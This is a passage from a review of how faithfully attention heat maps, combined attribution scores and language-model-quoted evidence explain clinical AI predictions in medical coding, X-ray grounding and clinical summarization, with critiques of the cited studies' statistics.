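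They then edited the sentences, for example changing "Small right pleural effusion is stable" to "Small left pleural effusion is stable". The heat map should have moved to the other lung and matched the original region less well, but the AUC hardly fell, even for sentences that mention only one side. Replacing the sentence with a random one from another report also made almost no difference. The AUC dropped clearly only when they compared the map with regions marked on a different patient's X-ray. GLoRIA's maps therefore depended mostly on the image, and the AUC of 0.69 was a misleading measure of how well they followed the text.

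A radiologist also rated the maps poorly. On a five-point scale, they averaged 3.1 for covering the right region, 1.8 for avoiding other regions and 1.7 for being intuitive.

McInerney and colleagues also gave the model an extra vector to attend to when no part of the image matched the sentence. In a retrained version of GLoRIA, this raised the AUC only from 0.56 to 0.57. Hiding random words during training raised it to 0.61, so the main problem was probably not that the model had nowhere to put spare attention.

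### Editing a concept in a clinical note

The same kind of test works for medical coding. Change one clinical fact, leave everything else alone, and record both the code's probability and its highlight. All the sentences in this table are invented:

| Concept | Original | Edited | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "X-ray shows new pneumonia." | "X-ray shows no pneumonia." | The pneumonia code becomes unlikely. |
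| Family history | "Patient had breast cancer." | "Mother had breast cancer." | The code for a personal history of breast cancer gives way to the one for a family history, with "Mother" highlighted. |
| Copied text | "Admitted with hip fracture." | "Admitted with hip fracture. From 2019 summary: treated for pneumonia." | The pneumonia code stays unlikely. |

The probability and the highlight have to be read together:

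- If the probability changes as it should and the highlight moves to the edited words, the highlight reflects the concept, at least in this case.
- If the probability changes but the highlight does not, the edit probably acted through the vectors. After the negation edit, for example, "pneumonia" could keep its weight while its vector now includes the effect of "no". The heat map would then give no sign of why the prediction changed.
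- If neither changes when the code should have become unlikely, the model may have ignored the concept, or other evidence in the note may still support the code.
- If only the highlight changes, it responds to wording that has little effect on the prediction.

To run the test properly, researchers should:

1. Choose notes in which the model predicts the code correctly, and edit every mention of the condition. A discharge summary that denies pneumonia in one sentence and lists it as a diagnosis in another is contradictory, and the model could reasonably keep the code. For the copied-text test, start instead with notes that do not support the code.
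2. Make a control edit of the same length that leaves the answer unchanged, such as replacing "new pneumonia" with "mild pneumonia". For copied text, add an old paragraph of similar length that contains no diagnosis.
3. Have a clinician check that the edited notes make sense and confirm which codes should change.
4. Compare the effect of the real edit with that of the control on the same notes, and repeat the test with several seeds. A highlight that moves just as much after the control edit is merely unstable.

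In one error, HiLAT predicted severe sepsis for a patient whose coders had not assigned that code, and it highlighted "possible septic physiology". Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had not learned what "possible" means, but a single highlight cannot establish that. Replacing "possible" with "confirmed" and then with "no" would test it directly. If the predicted probability of severe sepsis stayed about the same in all three versions, and nothing else in the note supported the code, their conclusion would be much more convincing.

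## Training models and combining scores to match clinical evidence

To make highlights look more like a coder's, a developer can train the model differently or keep the model and calculate the highlights another way. Both approaches have raised plausibility scores, but a more plausible highlight is not necessarily more faithful.

### Training attention on marked evidence

Cheng and colleagues, who built MDACE, used its marked spans to train the attention weights directly. Suppose a coder marked $K$ tokens as evidence for code $\ell$. The target $p_\ell$ puts a weight of $1/K$ on each of those tokens and zero on the rest. Training then adds a penalty to the ordinary coding loss, based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of weights is from another. A standard way to write it is

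$$L=L_{\text{coding}}+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{n}p_{\ell,n}\ln\frac{p_{\ell,n}}{\alpha_{\ell,n}},$$

where the first sum covers the codes with marked evidence, tokens with a target of zero add nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero only when attention is spread evenly over the marked tokens.

Suppose the coder marks the last two words of the toy note "ciprofloxacin for urinary infection". The attention weights on those words are 0.24 and 0.64, which gives a divergence of 0.25. Moving both weights to 0.5 removes the penalty, but the probability of the code falls from 0.56 to 0.38 because the antibiotic no longer contributes. Training on the coding loss then adjusts the rest of the model to recover the code.

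The model could do this by learning to treat the diagnosis as stronger evidence. The encoder could instead copy half of the antibiotic's support into the vector at "infection", raising that vector's support from 1 to 6 and the probability to 0.88. The heat map would then match the coder's marks exactly, but deleting "ciprofloxacin" would still lower the probability to 0.38. The added loss would be the same for both solutions.

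Edin and colleagues compared this kind of training with the standard kind, using ten seeds for each. The training data included 47,719 MIMIC-III notes with codes only and 181 MDACE notes with marked spans. These are the F1 scores against the coders' evidence, with standard deviations across seeds:

| Highlighting method | Standard training | Supervised attention |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 42.2 ± 3.7 |
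| Input times gradient | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 32.0 ± 1.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 ± 3.2 | 32.2 ± 1.7 |
| DeepLIFT | 31.2 ± 1.5 | 31.3 ± 1.2 |

The gain for attention is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due only to random variation between seeds. For input times gradient, the results across seeds suggest that a gain of more than about 1.6 points is unlikely. The models coded about equally well, with an F1 of 67.7 after standard training and 67.5 after supervised training.

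### Whether the model's reasoning changed

Edin and colleagues hypothesize that the training mainly fixed a weakness in attention highlights and did little to improve the model's logic. If the model had learned to rely on better words, the gradient methods should have highlighted those words too.

Gradient scores are probably sensitive enough to register such a change, since two other training methods, described below, raised the F1 of input times gradient by about 1.5 points. It is also possible that the standard model already relied mostly on the right words and had little left to learn. In that case, too, the training would mainly have changed the display.

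The small number of marked notes is a more serious alternative explanation. With 181 examples, a model might learn a general pattern, such as attending to words instead of brackets, without learning new evidence for thousands of codes. A much larger marked dataset might therefore change the model's reasoning. The general pattern would be enough to explain most of the gain, because setting the scores of special tokens to zero raised attention's F1 by two thirds as much as the training did.

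Edin and colleagues also suggest that supervised training may keep information at the position of the word it came from. Such a change inside the model should make attention more faithful relative to the gradient methods, but their results show no clear sign of this. Attention's sufficiency score, where lower is better, was 1.7 times that of input × gradient in the standard model and 1.6 times in the supervised one. Its comprehensiveness score was better by 0.07 and 0.08, respectively.

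The evidence therefore indirectly suggests that supervised training changed what is highlighted rather than how the model reasons. A more direct test would mask the evidence the coder marked in each note and, separately, other clues such as drug names. If supervised training improved the reasoning, masking the marked evidence should harm predictions more, relative to masking the other clues, in the supervised model than in the standard one.

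### Multiplying attention by a gradient score

Edin and colleagues noticed that attention and input times gradient often made different mistakes. Their method AttInGrad multiplies the two scores:

$$s_{\ell,n}=\alpha_{\ell,n}\left\|x_n\odot\frac{\partial f_\ell}{\partial x_n}\right\|_2.$$

The second factor is the input-times-gradient score. A token needs a reasonably high score from both methods to rank near the top, as in this invented example for a pneumonia code:

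| Token | Attention | Input times gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| with | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| pneumonia | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.120 |
| full stop | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |

Attention ranks the full stop first and input times gradient ranks "Admitted" first, but their product ranks "pneumonia" well ahead of both. This works only if "pneumonia" gets enough attention. If its weight were 0.01 and the full stop's were 0.89, "pneumonia" would have the lowest product of the four. AttInGrad can therefore fail when the encoder has moved nearly all the useful information to other tokens, which may be why its F1 varies more between seeds than that of input times gradient (a standard deviation of 3.2 against 1.2).

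On the MDACE test notes, AttInGrad did about as well as supervised attention while using a model trained without any marked spans:

| | Attention, standard model | Attention, supervised model | AttInGrad, standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 41.5 |
| Empty explanations | 21.1% | 13.5% | 3.0% |
| Marked spans with at least one token found | 53.2% | 60.5% | 59.3% |
| Marked tokens found among the top five | 40.3% | 45.3% | 44.9% |

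An explanation is empty when no token scores above the cut-off for highlighting. Edin and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 on 60 other MDACE notes, so the first three rows depend on some marked evidence. The last row needs no cut-off and shows the same pattern, so the cut-off does not explain why AttInGrad is competitive. AttInGrad also beat ordinary attention on the larger set of 242 notes, with an F1 of 41.5 compared with 36.4.

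Part of the improvement comes from giving less weight to special tokens. When those tokens' scores are set to zero, AttInGrad's lead over attention in the standard model shrinks from 5.0 points to 2.2. Edin and colleagues conclude that something else must also contribute. The remaining gap is only about 1.5 standard errors if the scores are treated as independent, but both methods explained the same ten models, so a paired comparison would be more informative.

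Beckh and colleagues took the supervised model with the best explanation scores and found that its AttInGrad highlights included at least one correct token in roughly 80% of cases, though exact matches were much rarer. One correct token may be enough to lead a coder to the right sentence. Because they chose the best seed, a typical training run would probably do somewhat worse.

### Training models to ignore irrelevant words

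Edin and colleagues also tried to make the model itself depend less on irrelevant words, again without using marked evidence. They adapted three methods that other researchers had used to make models robust to small changes in their input.

Gradient regularization adds a penalty for large gradients:

$$L_{\text{coding}}+\lambda_1\left\|\nabla_X L_{\text{coding}}\right\|_2.$$

This discourages a model whose coding error changes sharply when a word's embedding moves slightly. Token masking starts from a trained model and looks for a mask $M$ that hides as much of the note as possible while preserving the prediction, by minimizing

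$$\|M\|_1+\beta\,\|f(X)-f(X_M)\|_1.$$

Here $M$ is near one for tokens to keep and near zero for tokens to hide, and $X_M$ is the masked note. Further training then optimizes the model to give the same predictions for the masked note as for the full one, while staying close to the original model's predictions. The third method adds a small amount of noise to the embeddings, choosing the noise that causes the largest possible error, and trains the model to assign the correct codes despite the noise.

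| F1 against marked evidence | Standard | Gradient regularization | Token masking | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6 | 37.7 | 37.0 | 35.4 |
| Input times gradient | 31.6 | 33.0 | 33.1 | 31.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 31.4 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.3 |

Gradient regularization and token masking slightly improved the gradient-based highlights without hurting coding performance. Adversarial noise did not help. The effects of these training methods on AttInGrad's results were well within the variation between seeds, so nearly all the benefit of combining AttInGrad with token masking comes from AttInGrad.

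The small gains are still interesting because they appear in the gradient methods, where supervised attention had almost no effect. They could mean that the model relied on fewer irrelevant words. Edin and colleagues tested this by measuring entropy, which is lower when a highlight concentrates on fewer tokens. For input times gradient, entropy was 0.74 after standard training and 0.73 to 0.74 after the other two training methods. Edin and colleagues consider this inconclusive because other changes in the scores could have hidden the effect.

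### Learning from evidence chosen by a language model

Supervised attention needs marked notes, which are scarce. Li and colleagues used a large language model, Gemini 2-Flash, to mark notes. They gave it a note and an assigned code, and it returned the passages that supported the code. They used these passages, called rationales, to train smaller coding models in two ways.

One approach adds a second loss to PLM-ICD. With $M_{\ell,n}=1$ for a token in the rationale and 0 for any other, the added loss for one note is

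$$L_{\text{rationale}}=-\sum_{\ell}\sum_n\big[M_{\ell,n}\ln\alpha_{\ell,n}+(1-M_{\ell,n})\ln(1-\alpha_{\ell,n})\big].$$

This loss treats every token as a separate yes-or-no question, although attention weights must sum to one. For a rationale of ten tokens, the loss is therefore lowest when each token has a weight of 0.1. This is the same target as with the KL penalty, but codes with longer rationales have more influence. For a code without a rationale, the loss is lowest when attention is spread evenly over the note, which is a reasonable heat map when there is nothing to highlight.

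The other approach turns coding into entity recognition, the task of finding and labelling phrases. Each rationale becomes an entity labelled with its code, and a code counts as predicted when the model finds a phrase for it. Li and colleagues used different data for the two approaches, so each has its own baseline. All the results are F1 scores for the 50 most frequent codes:

| Model | Evidence, exact spans | Evidence, tokens | Coding, macro | Coding, micro |
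|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 2.7 | 9.5 | 68.2 | 73.4 |
| PLM-ICD with the joint loss | 3.9 | 10.6 | 67.9 | 73.3 |
| PLM-ICD, second baseline | 4.1 | 8.1 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Entity recognition | 26.5 | 21.8 | 53.5 | 67.8 |

The joint loss improved plausibility by about one point and hardly affected coding. Entity recognition improved plausibility far more, but lowered macro-F1, which gives every code equal weight, by 7.6 points. Micro-F1, which pools all predictions, fell by less than half a point, so performance probably fell most on the less common codes.

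The comparison exaggerates the gap in plausibility. Li and colleagues highlighted the 50 most-attended tokens for PLM-ICD, and tokens chosen one by one rarely form a complete span. In RD-IV-10, the evidence for a code averages about 13 tokens, so highlighting 50 would give a token F1 of only about 41 even if the ranking were perfect. The entity-recognition model can vary how many tokens it highlights.

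These scores partly measure how well a model follows the annotators' habits. When Li and colleagues added examples from five annotated notes to the prompt, Gemini's token F1 for hypertension rose from 27.0 to 53.8. Gemini could presumably recognize hypertension without the examples, so they probably showed it which mentions to include and where to begin and end a span. For entity-recognition models trained on Gemini's output, adding the examples raised token F1 from 55.8 to 64.9 for hypertension but lowered it from 53.2 to 49.7 for type 2 diabetes.

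### Human rationales in cancer reports

Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, used human rationales on a far larger scale. Their models read pathology reports from three American cancer registries and predicted which of 69 sites the cancer started in. The dataset has 128,649 reports and 99,125 rationales, passages that specialists highlighted to justify the site. A rationale averages about 14 words, or 4% of a report.

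They added each rationale to the training data as a short document of its own, labelled with the cancer site. As a control, they trained other models on the same number of additional full reports. They tested an ordinary transformer for long clinical texts and a version with extra attention layers for words and phrases:

| Training data | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: macro-F1 | Extra attention: accuracy | Extra attention: macro-F1 |
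|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| Plus 96,679 rationales | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| Plus 96,679 more reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |

Adding reports helped more than adding rationales in every comparison, although the gap was small for the model with extra attention. Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more reports if accuracy is the goal. The control matched the number of added documents, but not the amount of text or the specialists' time. A typical report is over 40 times as long as a rationale. If highlighting a passage takes a few seconds once someone has read the report, collecting rationales along with labels could still be worthwhile.

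The published confidence intervals for macro-F1 are also too narrow. They match the formula for a simple proportion of the 22,012 test reports, but macro-F1 gives a rare site with fewer than ten test reports as much weight as breast cancer.

Metzner and colleagues measured explainability by checking how many of the rationale's words were among the words the model attended to most in 2,446 test reports. Training on reports and rationales together gave the highest overlap. Adding more reports worked about as well for word-level attention, but rationales had a clearer advantage for phrase-level attention. Training on rationales alone gave the lowest overlap, perhaps because those models never had to find the evidence in a long report.

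In another experiment, they removed the rationales from the reports before training. The model with extra attention had an accuracy of 0.900 on full reports, the same as when it was trained on full reports. The rest of a report therefore contains enough clues to learn the task, and a model can code well without depending on the passage a specialist would point to.

These results are weak evidence about supervised attention, because adding a rationale as a separate document does not direct the model's attention within the full report. In a pilot experiment, Metzner and colleagues added an attention layer to the ordinary model and used the rationales to restrict it. Macro-F1 was 0.573, compared with 0.547 for the ordinary model and 0.562 for the ordinary model trained with rationales as extra documents. They did not pursue the restricted layer because extra documents worked better with their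 other model (0.592). The added layer may account for some of the gain, so the pilot does not show whether guiding attention helps.

The rationales also cover only reports that an earlier automatic coding system had got wrong, because specialists wrote them when they disagreed with the system during quality control. Rationales for more typical reports might have a different effect.

### Convincing highlights for wrong codes

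Training on marked evidence rewards attention to phrases that name a condition, even when the model relies on something else. If a model predicts a urinary tract infection only because the text mentions ciprofloxacin, this training could move the highlight from the drug to an old diagnosis. Readers would then no longer see that the model had mistakenly relied on the drug alone.

Edin and colleagues argue that when a model is wrong or relies on irrelevant features, its explanation can look plausible only if it does not reflect the model's actual reasoning. This claim is slightly too strong, because some notes are ambiguous enough to mislead a person in the same way. But it is a good reason to put faithfulness first, as they recommend, and to improve plausibility by bringing the model's reasoning closer to a coder's.

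Because wrongly predicted codes have no marked evidence in MDACE, the nearest available figures compare correct codes that the model predicted with correct codes that it missed. They give the share of explanations that were empty:

| Method | Codes the model predicted | Codes the model missed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, standard model | 9.1% | 47.2% |
| Attention, supervised model | 4.2% | 33.4% |
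| AttInGrad, standard model | 0.2% | 8.9% |

With ordinary attention, the heat map was blank for nearly half of the codes the model missed. AttInGrad filled most of those blanks, which is useful to a coder searching for evidence. But a blank heat map can also be a warning that the model found little to support a code. If AttInGrad also fills the blanks for wrongly predicted codes, coders lose that warning. Measuring how often this happens would require only the model's wrong predictions, with no new annotation.

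Entity recognition has a related weakness, because it highlights a phrase as evidence for every code it predicts, even when the code is wrong. In Li and colleagues' results, its precision was 61%, compared with 68% for PLM-ICD, so about 39% of its predicted codes were wrong by the hospital's labels.

How much harm this causes depends on what coders do with the highlights, which Edin and colleagues did not test. Overlap with marked evidence cannot answer the question, and neither can the overall accuracy of coders who use the system. In this invented example, a coder reviews 100 suggestions, of which 70 are correct:

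| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct codes accepted | 60 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Wrong codes accepted | 6 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Right decisions overall | 84% | 86% |

The highlights improve the coder's overall accuracy but also double the number of wrong codes that enter the record. A study of highlights should therefore report separately how often coders accept correct suggestions and how often they accept wrong ones. To detect a rise from 20% to 40% in the share of wrong suggestions accepted with 80% power, the study would need about 80 wrong suggestions per display type, and more in practice because each coder would judge many of them.

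Such a study should randomly assign each suggestion to appear with no highlight, with a highlight that has passed faithfulness tests, or with the passage a text search finds most similar to the code's description. If coders accepted more wrong codes with the text search's passages than with no highlight, it would be because the passages looked convincing.

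## Attention and quoted evidence in generative language models

A model such as PLM-ICD produces one final set of attention weights for each code, which gives one heat map to test. A language model that writes a summary produces many sets, because it writes one token at a time, and for each token every head in every layer computes its own weights over all the text so far. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces about 100,000 sets of weights for a 100-token summary. Some of this attention falls on the patient's record, and the rest goes to the instructions, the marker that begins the text and the words the model has already written.

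A language model can also quote the record in its answer, so developers can get evidence from its attention or its quotations. Either kind can be plausible without being faithful.

### Turning attention into a citation

To link a generated sentence to a passage in the record, developers have to pool the weights. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, do so for clinical summaries in four steps:

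1. Split the source into sentences $S_1, S_2, \dots$
2. For each generated token $t$, average the weight on each source token $i$ over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads:
$$\bar a_t(i)=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,i}.$$
3. Add up these averages within each source sentence. The sentence with the largest total becomes the token's source, and the total itself, $c_t=\max_j\sum_{i\in S_j}\bar a_t(i)$, measures how strongly the token attends to it.
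4. Cite every source sentence that enough tokens of the generated sentence share as their source. The average (or the maximum) of $c_t$ over those tokens is the sentence's "groundedness".

Suppose a chest X-ray report has one sentence about fluid around the right lung, which has decreased, one about fluid around the left lung, which has not changed, and one about the heart. The model writes "Pleural effusions have decreased". With invented numbers, the totals might be:

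| Generated token | Right lung | Left lung | Heart | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.004 | Right lung |
| effusions | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.003 | Left lung |
| have | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.007 | Right lung |
| decreased | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.004 | Right lung |

Three of the four tokens point to the sentence about the right lung, so with a threshold of one half the summary cites only that sentence. Groundedness is 0.021. In the vote, "have" counts as much as "decreased", although its attention is almost evenly divided. Long source sentences also have an advantage, because their totals include more tokens. As with attention rollout, a head that copies almost nothing counts as much as one that determines the next word.

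### An audit of clinical summaries

Yan and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a model with extra training on medical data. The models summarized 1,603 chest X-ray reports from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC and 1,405 online consultations between doctors and patients. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, then listed the source sentences behind each generated sentence, and Yan and colleagues used its lists as the correct answers. The table gives F1 scores for the citations:

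| Method | Qwen3, X-rays | Qwen3, consultations | HuatuoGPT, X-rays | HuatuoGPT, consultations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled attention | 92.2 | 88.5 | 97.2 | 94.1 |
| Model cites its own sources | 28.5 | 34.1 | 32.6 | 41.9 |
| Better of two embedding methods | 34.9 | 39.8 | 36.3 | 38.5 |
| Random | 27.3 | 31.0 | 28.0 | 30.3 |

Pooled attention did very well, but it was compared with weak methods. The embedding methods search for the source sentence most similar to the generated one, using either the summarizing model's own encoder or CLIP, a model built to match images with captions. Yan and colleagues also used a stronger sentence-matching model to detect unsupported claims, where it did about as well as attention for HuatuoGPT and better for Qwen3. They did not test it for citations, so it is unclear how much attention adds to a good text search.

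They also compared sentences whose citations exactly matched Claude's list with those whose citations did not:

| Model | Citation | Mean groundedness | Sentences that the source fully supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT | Correct | 0.021 | 63% |
| HuatuoGPT | Incorrect | 0.006 | 42% |
| Qwen3 | Correct | 0.023 | 58% |
| Qwen3 | Incorrect | 0.020 | 42% |

The table shows a looser connection between correct citation, high groundedness and support from the source than Yan and colleagues suggest when they call them "three views of the same underlying signal". Even with the right citation, 37% of HuatuoGPT's sentences contained something the source did not support. In one X-ray report, the fluid on the right had decreased and the fluid on the left was unchanged, and Qwen3 summarized this as "stable or decreased". A link to the right passages would help a reader notice the problem but would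 not correct the sentence.

Groundedness could still help decide which sentences a clinician should check. For HuatuoGPT, it separated supported from unsupported sentences with an AUC of 0.77, and withholding the 20% of sentences with the lowest scores raised the share of fully supported ones from 61.7% to 72.6%. Out of 100 sentences, that means withholding about 16 that aren't fully supported and 4 that are, which leaves about 22 without full support among the 80 shown.

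For Qwen3, the AUC was only 0.59 even with the best of six ways of combining the token scores, chosen on the same data. With a plain average it was 0.52, close to chance. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to medical training. But HuatuoGPT's developers started from Qwen2.5-VL, not Qwen3, so the models differ in other ways too.

Headings may also have lowered Qwen3's score. In both published X-ray examples, its summary opens with "IMPRESSION:". Claude labelled this heading unsupported, although the heading's groundedness was among the highest in the summary. Sentence position may also confound the results, because groundedness tended to fall from the first sentence of a summary to the last, and the invented claims in the published examples came at the end. Ranking sentences by position alone would show how much of the signal comes from position.

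### Two meanings of "faithful"

Yan and colleagues call a sentence faithful if the source supports it, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg use the word for an explanation that reflects how the model produced its output. A model can meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

In one consultation, the patient had a skin condition and infertility. Qwen3 wrote that the skin condition is often linked to PCOS, a hormonal disorder, and that PCOS might explain the infertility. Nobody in the consultation had mentioned PCOS, so the sentence was unfaithful to the source. An explanation that pointed to the words for the skin condition and the infertility could still have been faithful to the model, because those words probably led it to mention PCOS.

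A model might write "heart size is normal" mainly because so many X-ray reports contain that phrase. If the report being summarized contains the same finding, the summary is accurate and the cited sentence supports it, even though the model would have written the same thing without that sentence.

Claude's lists cannot show this. Claude was asked which passages each sentence "is derived from", but it saw only the text and could judge only whether the content matched. The citation scores therefore measure plausibility as judged by a language model instead of a clinician. Yan and colleagues themselves call attention-based attribution "correlational, not causal".

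### Removing the cited passage

The removal tests used on coding models also work on generated text. An analyst can keep the generated sentence $y$ fixed and measure how much less likely it becomes when passage $s$ is missing from the source $x$:

$$\Delta(s)=\ln p(y\mid x)-\ln p(y\mid x\setminus s).$$

If the probability of the sentence falls from 0.2 to 0.02, $\Delta$ is 2.3. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes such a test, which removes the highest-ranked passages, and notes that the test measures likelihood rather than whether the answer is correct.

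Another option is to remove the passage and have the model write a new text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) does this with short biographies and checks whether the new text still implies the original sentence. Removing the passage had a limited effect because models can produce plausible text from memory. A small effect can therefore mean either that the citation was wrong or that the model could write the sentence without the source.

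*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) keeps the words in place but stops the model from attending to them, which avoids shifting the position of later words. This is equivalent to removing the words only if the block applies while the model reads the record as well as while it writes. Otherwise, the vectors of other words may already contain information from the blocked ones.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), on models that combine images and text, offers an intuition for why pooled attention might predict the results of such tests. An attention weight controls how much of a source vector enters the vector of the generated token. But the effect also depends on what the source vector contains, which is why "ciprofloxacin" could determine the code in the toy note with less than a tenth of the attention.

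Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how well attention matches each sentence's effect on a model's answer to a yes-or-no question about a passage. They removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change in the log-odds of the answer. Attention patterns were very similar across five open models, with one model's patterns typically explaining about 90% of the variation in another's. But attention typically explained 0.5% or less of the variation in the effects of removing sentences.

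These figures compare one model's attention with another model's removal effects, but that cannot explain such a low correlation, since the two models' attention patterns were nearly the same. The correlation may be low because attention weights are never negative, while removing a sentence can push the answer towards either "yes" or "no". If attention identified the influential sentences perfectly and half of them supported each answer, the correlation could still be close to zero. Comparing attention with the size of the effect, regardless of its direction, would be a fairer test.

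### Evidence that a language model quotes

Asking a language model for the evidence produces more plausible highlights than attention does. Li and colleagues compared the passages that language models quoted for each assigned code with the human annotations in RD-IV-10. They also scored attention highlights of 200 tokens from the three coding models. The first column of this table counts matching tokens in the same position, and the second counts matching words anywhere in the note:

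| Source of the evidence | F1, same position | F1, any position |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 30.1 | 37.3 |
| LLaMA-3.3 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| LLaMA-3.3, compressed | 27.2 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.6 | 26.0 |
| PLM-ICD attention | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| LAAT attention | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| CAML attention | 3.1 | 6.5 |

The compressed LLaMA model needs about 40 gigabytes of memory, so a hospital could run it without sending records to an outside company.

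As in Li and colleagues' training experiments, highlighting a fixed number of tokens limits attention's F1. With 200 tokens, even a perfect ranking would get an F1 of only about 12 for position. When they highlighted 50 tokens for the 50 most frequent codes, PLM-ICD scored 12.0 for words in any position and Gemini 2 Flash scored 31.4. Gemini's lead was smaller in this test but still large.

Showing Gemini annotated examples from five summaries per code helped further. These are the F1 scores for words in any position:

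| Code | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 32.2 | 66.4 |
| High blood lipids | 59.7 | 78.2 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 34.8 | 56.2 |
| Long-term use of anticoagulants | 43.3 | 54.8 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 37.4 | 44.8 |

The average gain is 19 points, and the average relative increase per code is 49%. Some of this gain probably reflects the annotators' habits.

Google and Meta introduced Gemini 2 Flash and LLaMA-3.3 in December 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. More recently, *From Documents to Spans* (March 2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA model to write each piece of evidence before the code it supports. On MDACE, nearly 99% of the quotations appeared word for word in the note. The evidence overlapped a coder's span in 74.5% of cases, and in 54.2% of cases the shared tokens made up more than half of all the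 tokens in either span. These overlap figures are hit rates on a different dataset, so they aren't directly comparable with Gemini's F1.

The quotation can influence the code because the model writes the quotation first and attends to it when writing the code. In a version trained only on full documents, adding the evidence raised the F1 for coding from 36.8 to 43.9. This shows that training on evidence helps overall, but not that any particular quotation produced its code. The model could have selected the code while processing the note and then found a matching passage. Researchers could test this by replacing the quotation with an unrelated one from the same note, letting the model continue, and checking whether the code changes.

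### When one model explains another model's code

Suppose PLM-ICD assigns the code for urinary tract infection because the note mentions ciprofloxacin. A developer gives the note and the code to Gemini, which quotes "urinary tract infection" from the patient's history. The quotation is evidence for the code, and a coder would find it convincing, but it cannot explain why PLM-ICD predicted the code. Gemini received only the note and the code, so it would have given the same quotation if PLM-ICD had relied on the diagnosis itself, or if someone had picked the code at random.

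In one setup in *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a language model answers a medical question, and a search program then finds three research abstracts for each statement in the answer. With GPT-4o as the language model, the abstracts fully supported about 80% of the statements, but they cannot have produced them, because the search came afterwards.

Chlenski and colleagues tested whether different models rely on the same evidence, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. One model's confidence in "yes" typically explained 72% of the variation in another's, but the effects of removing sentences on one model explained only 45% of the variation in the effects on another. For removing single words, the figure fell to 17%. However, among questions with the same correct answer that both models got right, the effects of removal were more similar between models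 than confidence was.

Agreement was also better when one sentence was decisive. On the third of questions where a single passage gave Qwen 2.5-14B the strongest support, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for simple word matching and 29% for chance. On the remaining questions, Qwen identified it 47% of the time. These are general reading tests on models that are now old, but the pattern suggests that using one model's evidence to explain another's prediction is safest for codes such as hypertension, which a note usually names outright, and riskier for codes that depend on several scattered clues.

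### Which explanations clinicians prefer

Another advantage of free text over heat maps is that people like it. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) surveyed 32 clinicians about explanations for a model that predicts death in hospital from intensive-care admission notes. They recruited the clinicians, mostly nurses, through a freelancing website, so the participants did not necessarily work in intensive care. Each clinician saw four kinds of explanation: attention highlights, LIME highlights, similar past patients, and written reasons for and against the prediction.

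Fifteen clinicians ranked the written reasons first, 12 chose LIME and none chose attention. The difference between 15 and 12 could easily be due to chance, but the clinicians clearly rejected attention. Twenty-one participants complained that its highlights had little to do with the outcome, and several objected to highlighted words such as "of" and "with".

GPT-4 wrote the reasons from the note and the prediction, without access to the workings of the model that made the prediction. The attention weights came from inside that model. Clinicians liked the written reasons best, and 18 said these increased their confidence, although there was no basis for claiming that the reasons were faithful to how the model made its prediction. Each clinician saw one example of each method, and Hou and Wang had screened out examples with obvious errors. The survey therefore shows which format clinicians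 liked when it worked well, but it did not test whether they could tell a good explanation from a bad one.

### Checking written claims against the model

Some claims in a written explanation can be tested by intervention. Kamalov (October 2026) did this in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, with a model that uses test results rather than notes to predict whether mild cognitive impairment will progress to Alzheimer's disease within three years. Kamalov cites an earlier intensive-care study in which clinicians also preferred written explanations, although these contained unsupported statements.

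Kamalov started with 307 patients who had complete data. He hid every combination of four costly items (MRI, an amyloid brain scan, spinal fluid tests and a genetic test), and for 40 of the patients had language models explain the resulting predictions. When an explanation claimed that a missing test would or would not change the assessment, he restored the hidden result and ran the prediction again. A change of at least 10 percentage points counted as a real one. The table gives the share of such claims that were correct:

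| Instructions to the language model | Three open models | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No mention that tests are missing | 39% | 17% |
| Names the missing tests | 27% | 6% |
| Requires a fixed template | 41% | 82% |
| Template, with failed claims sent back for correction | 69% | 99.9% |

The open models usually claimed that a missing test would change the prediction, whereas Claude usually claimed that it would not, so their errors were in opposite directions. Neither had the information needed to determine this. The last row shows that a language model can correct a claim once a program has run the experiment and returned the result. It does not show that the model's own judgement improved, because the same experiment was used both to correct the claim and to score it.

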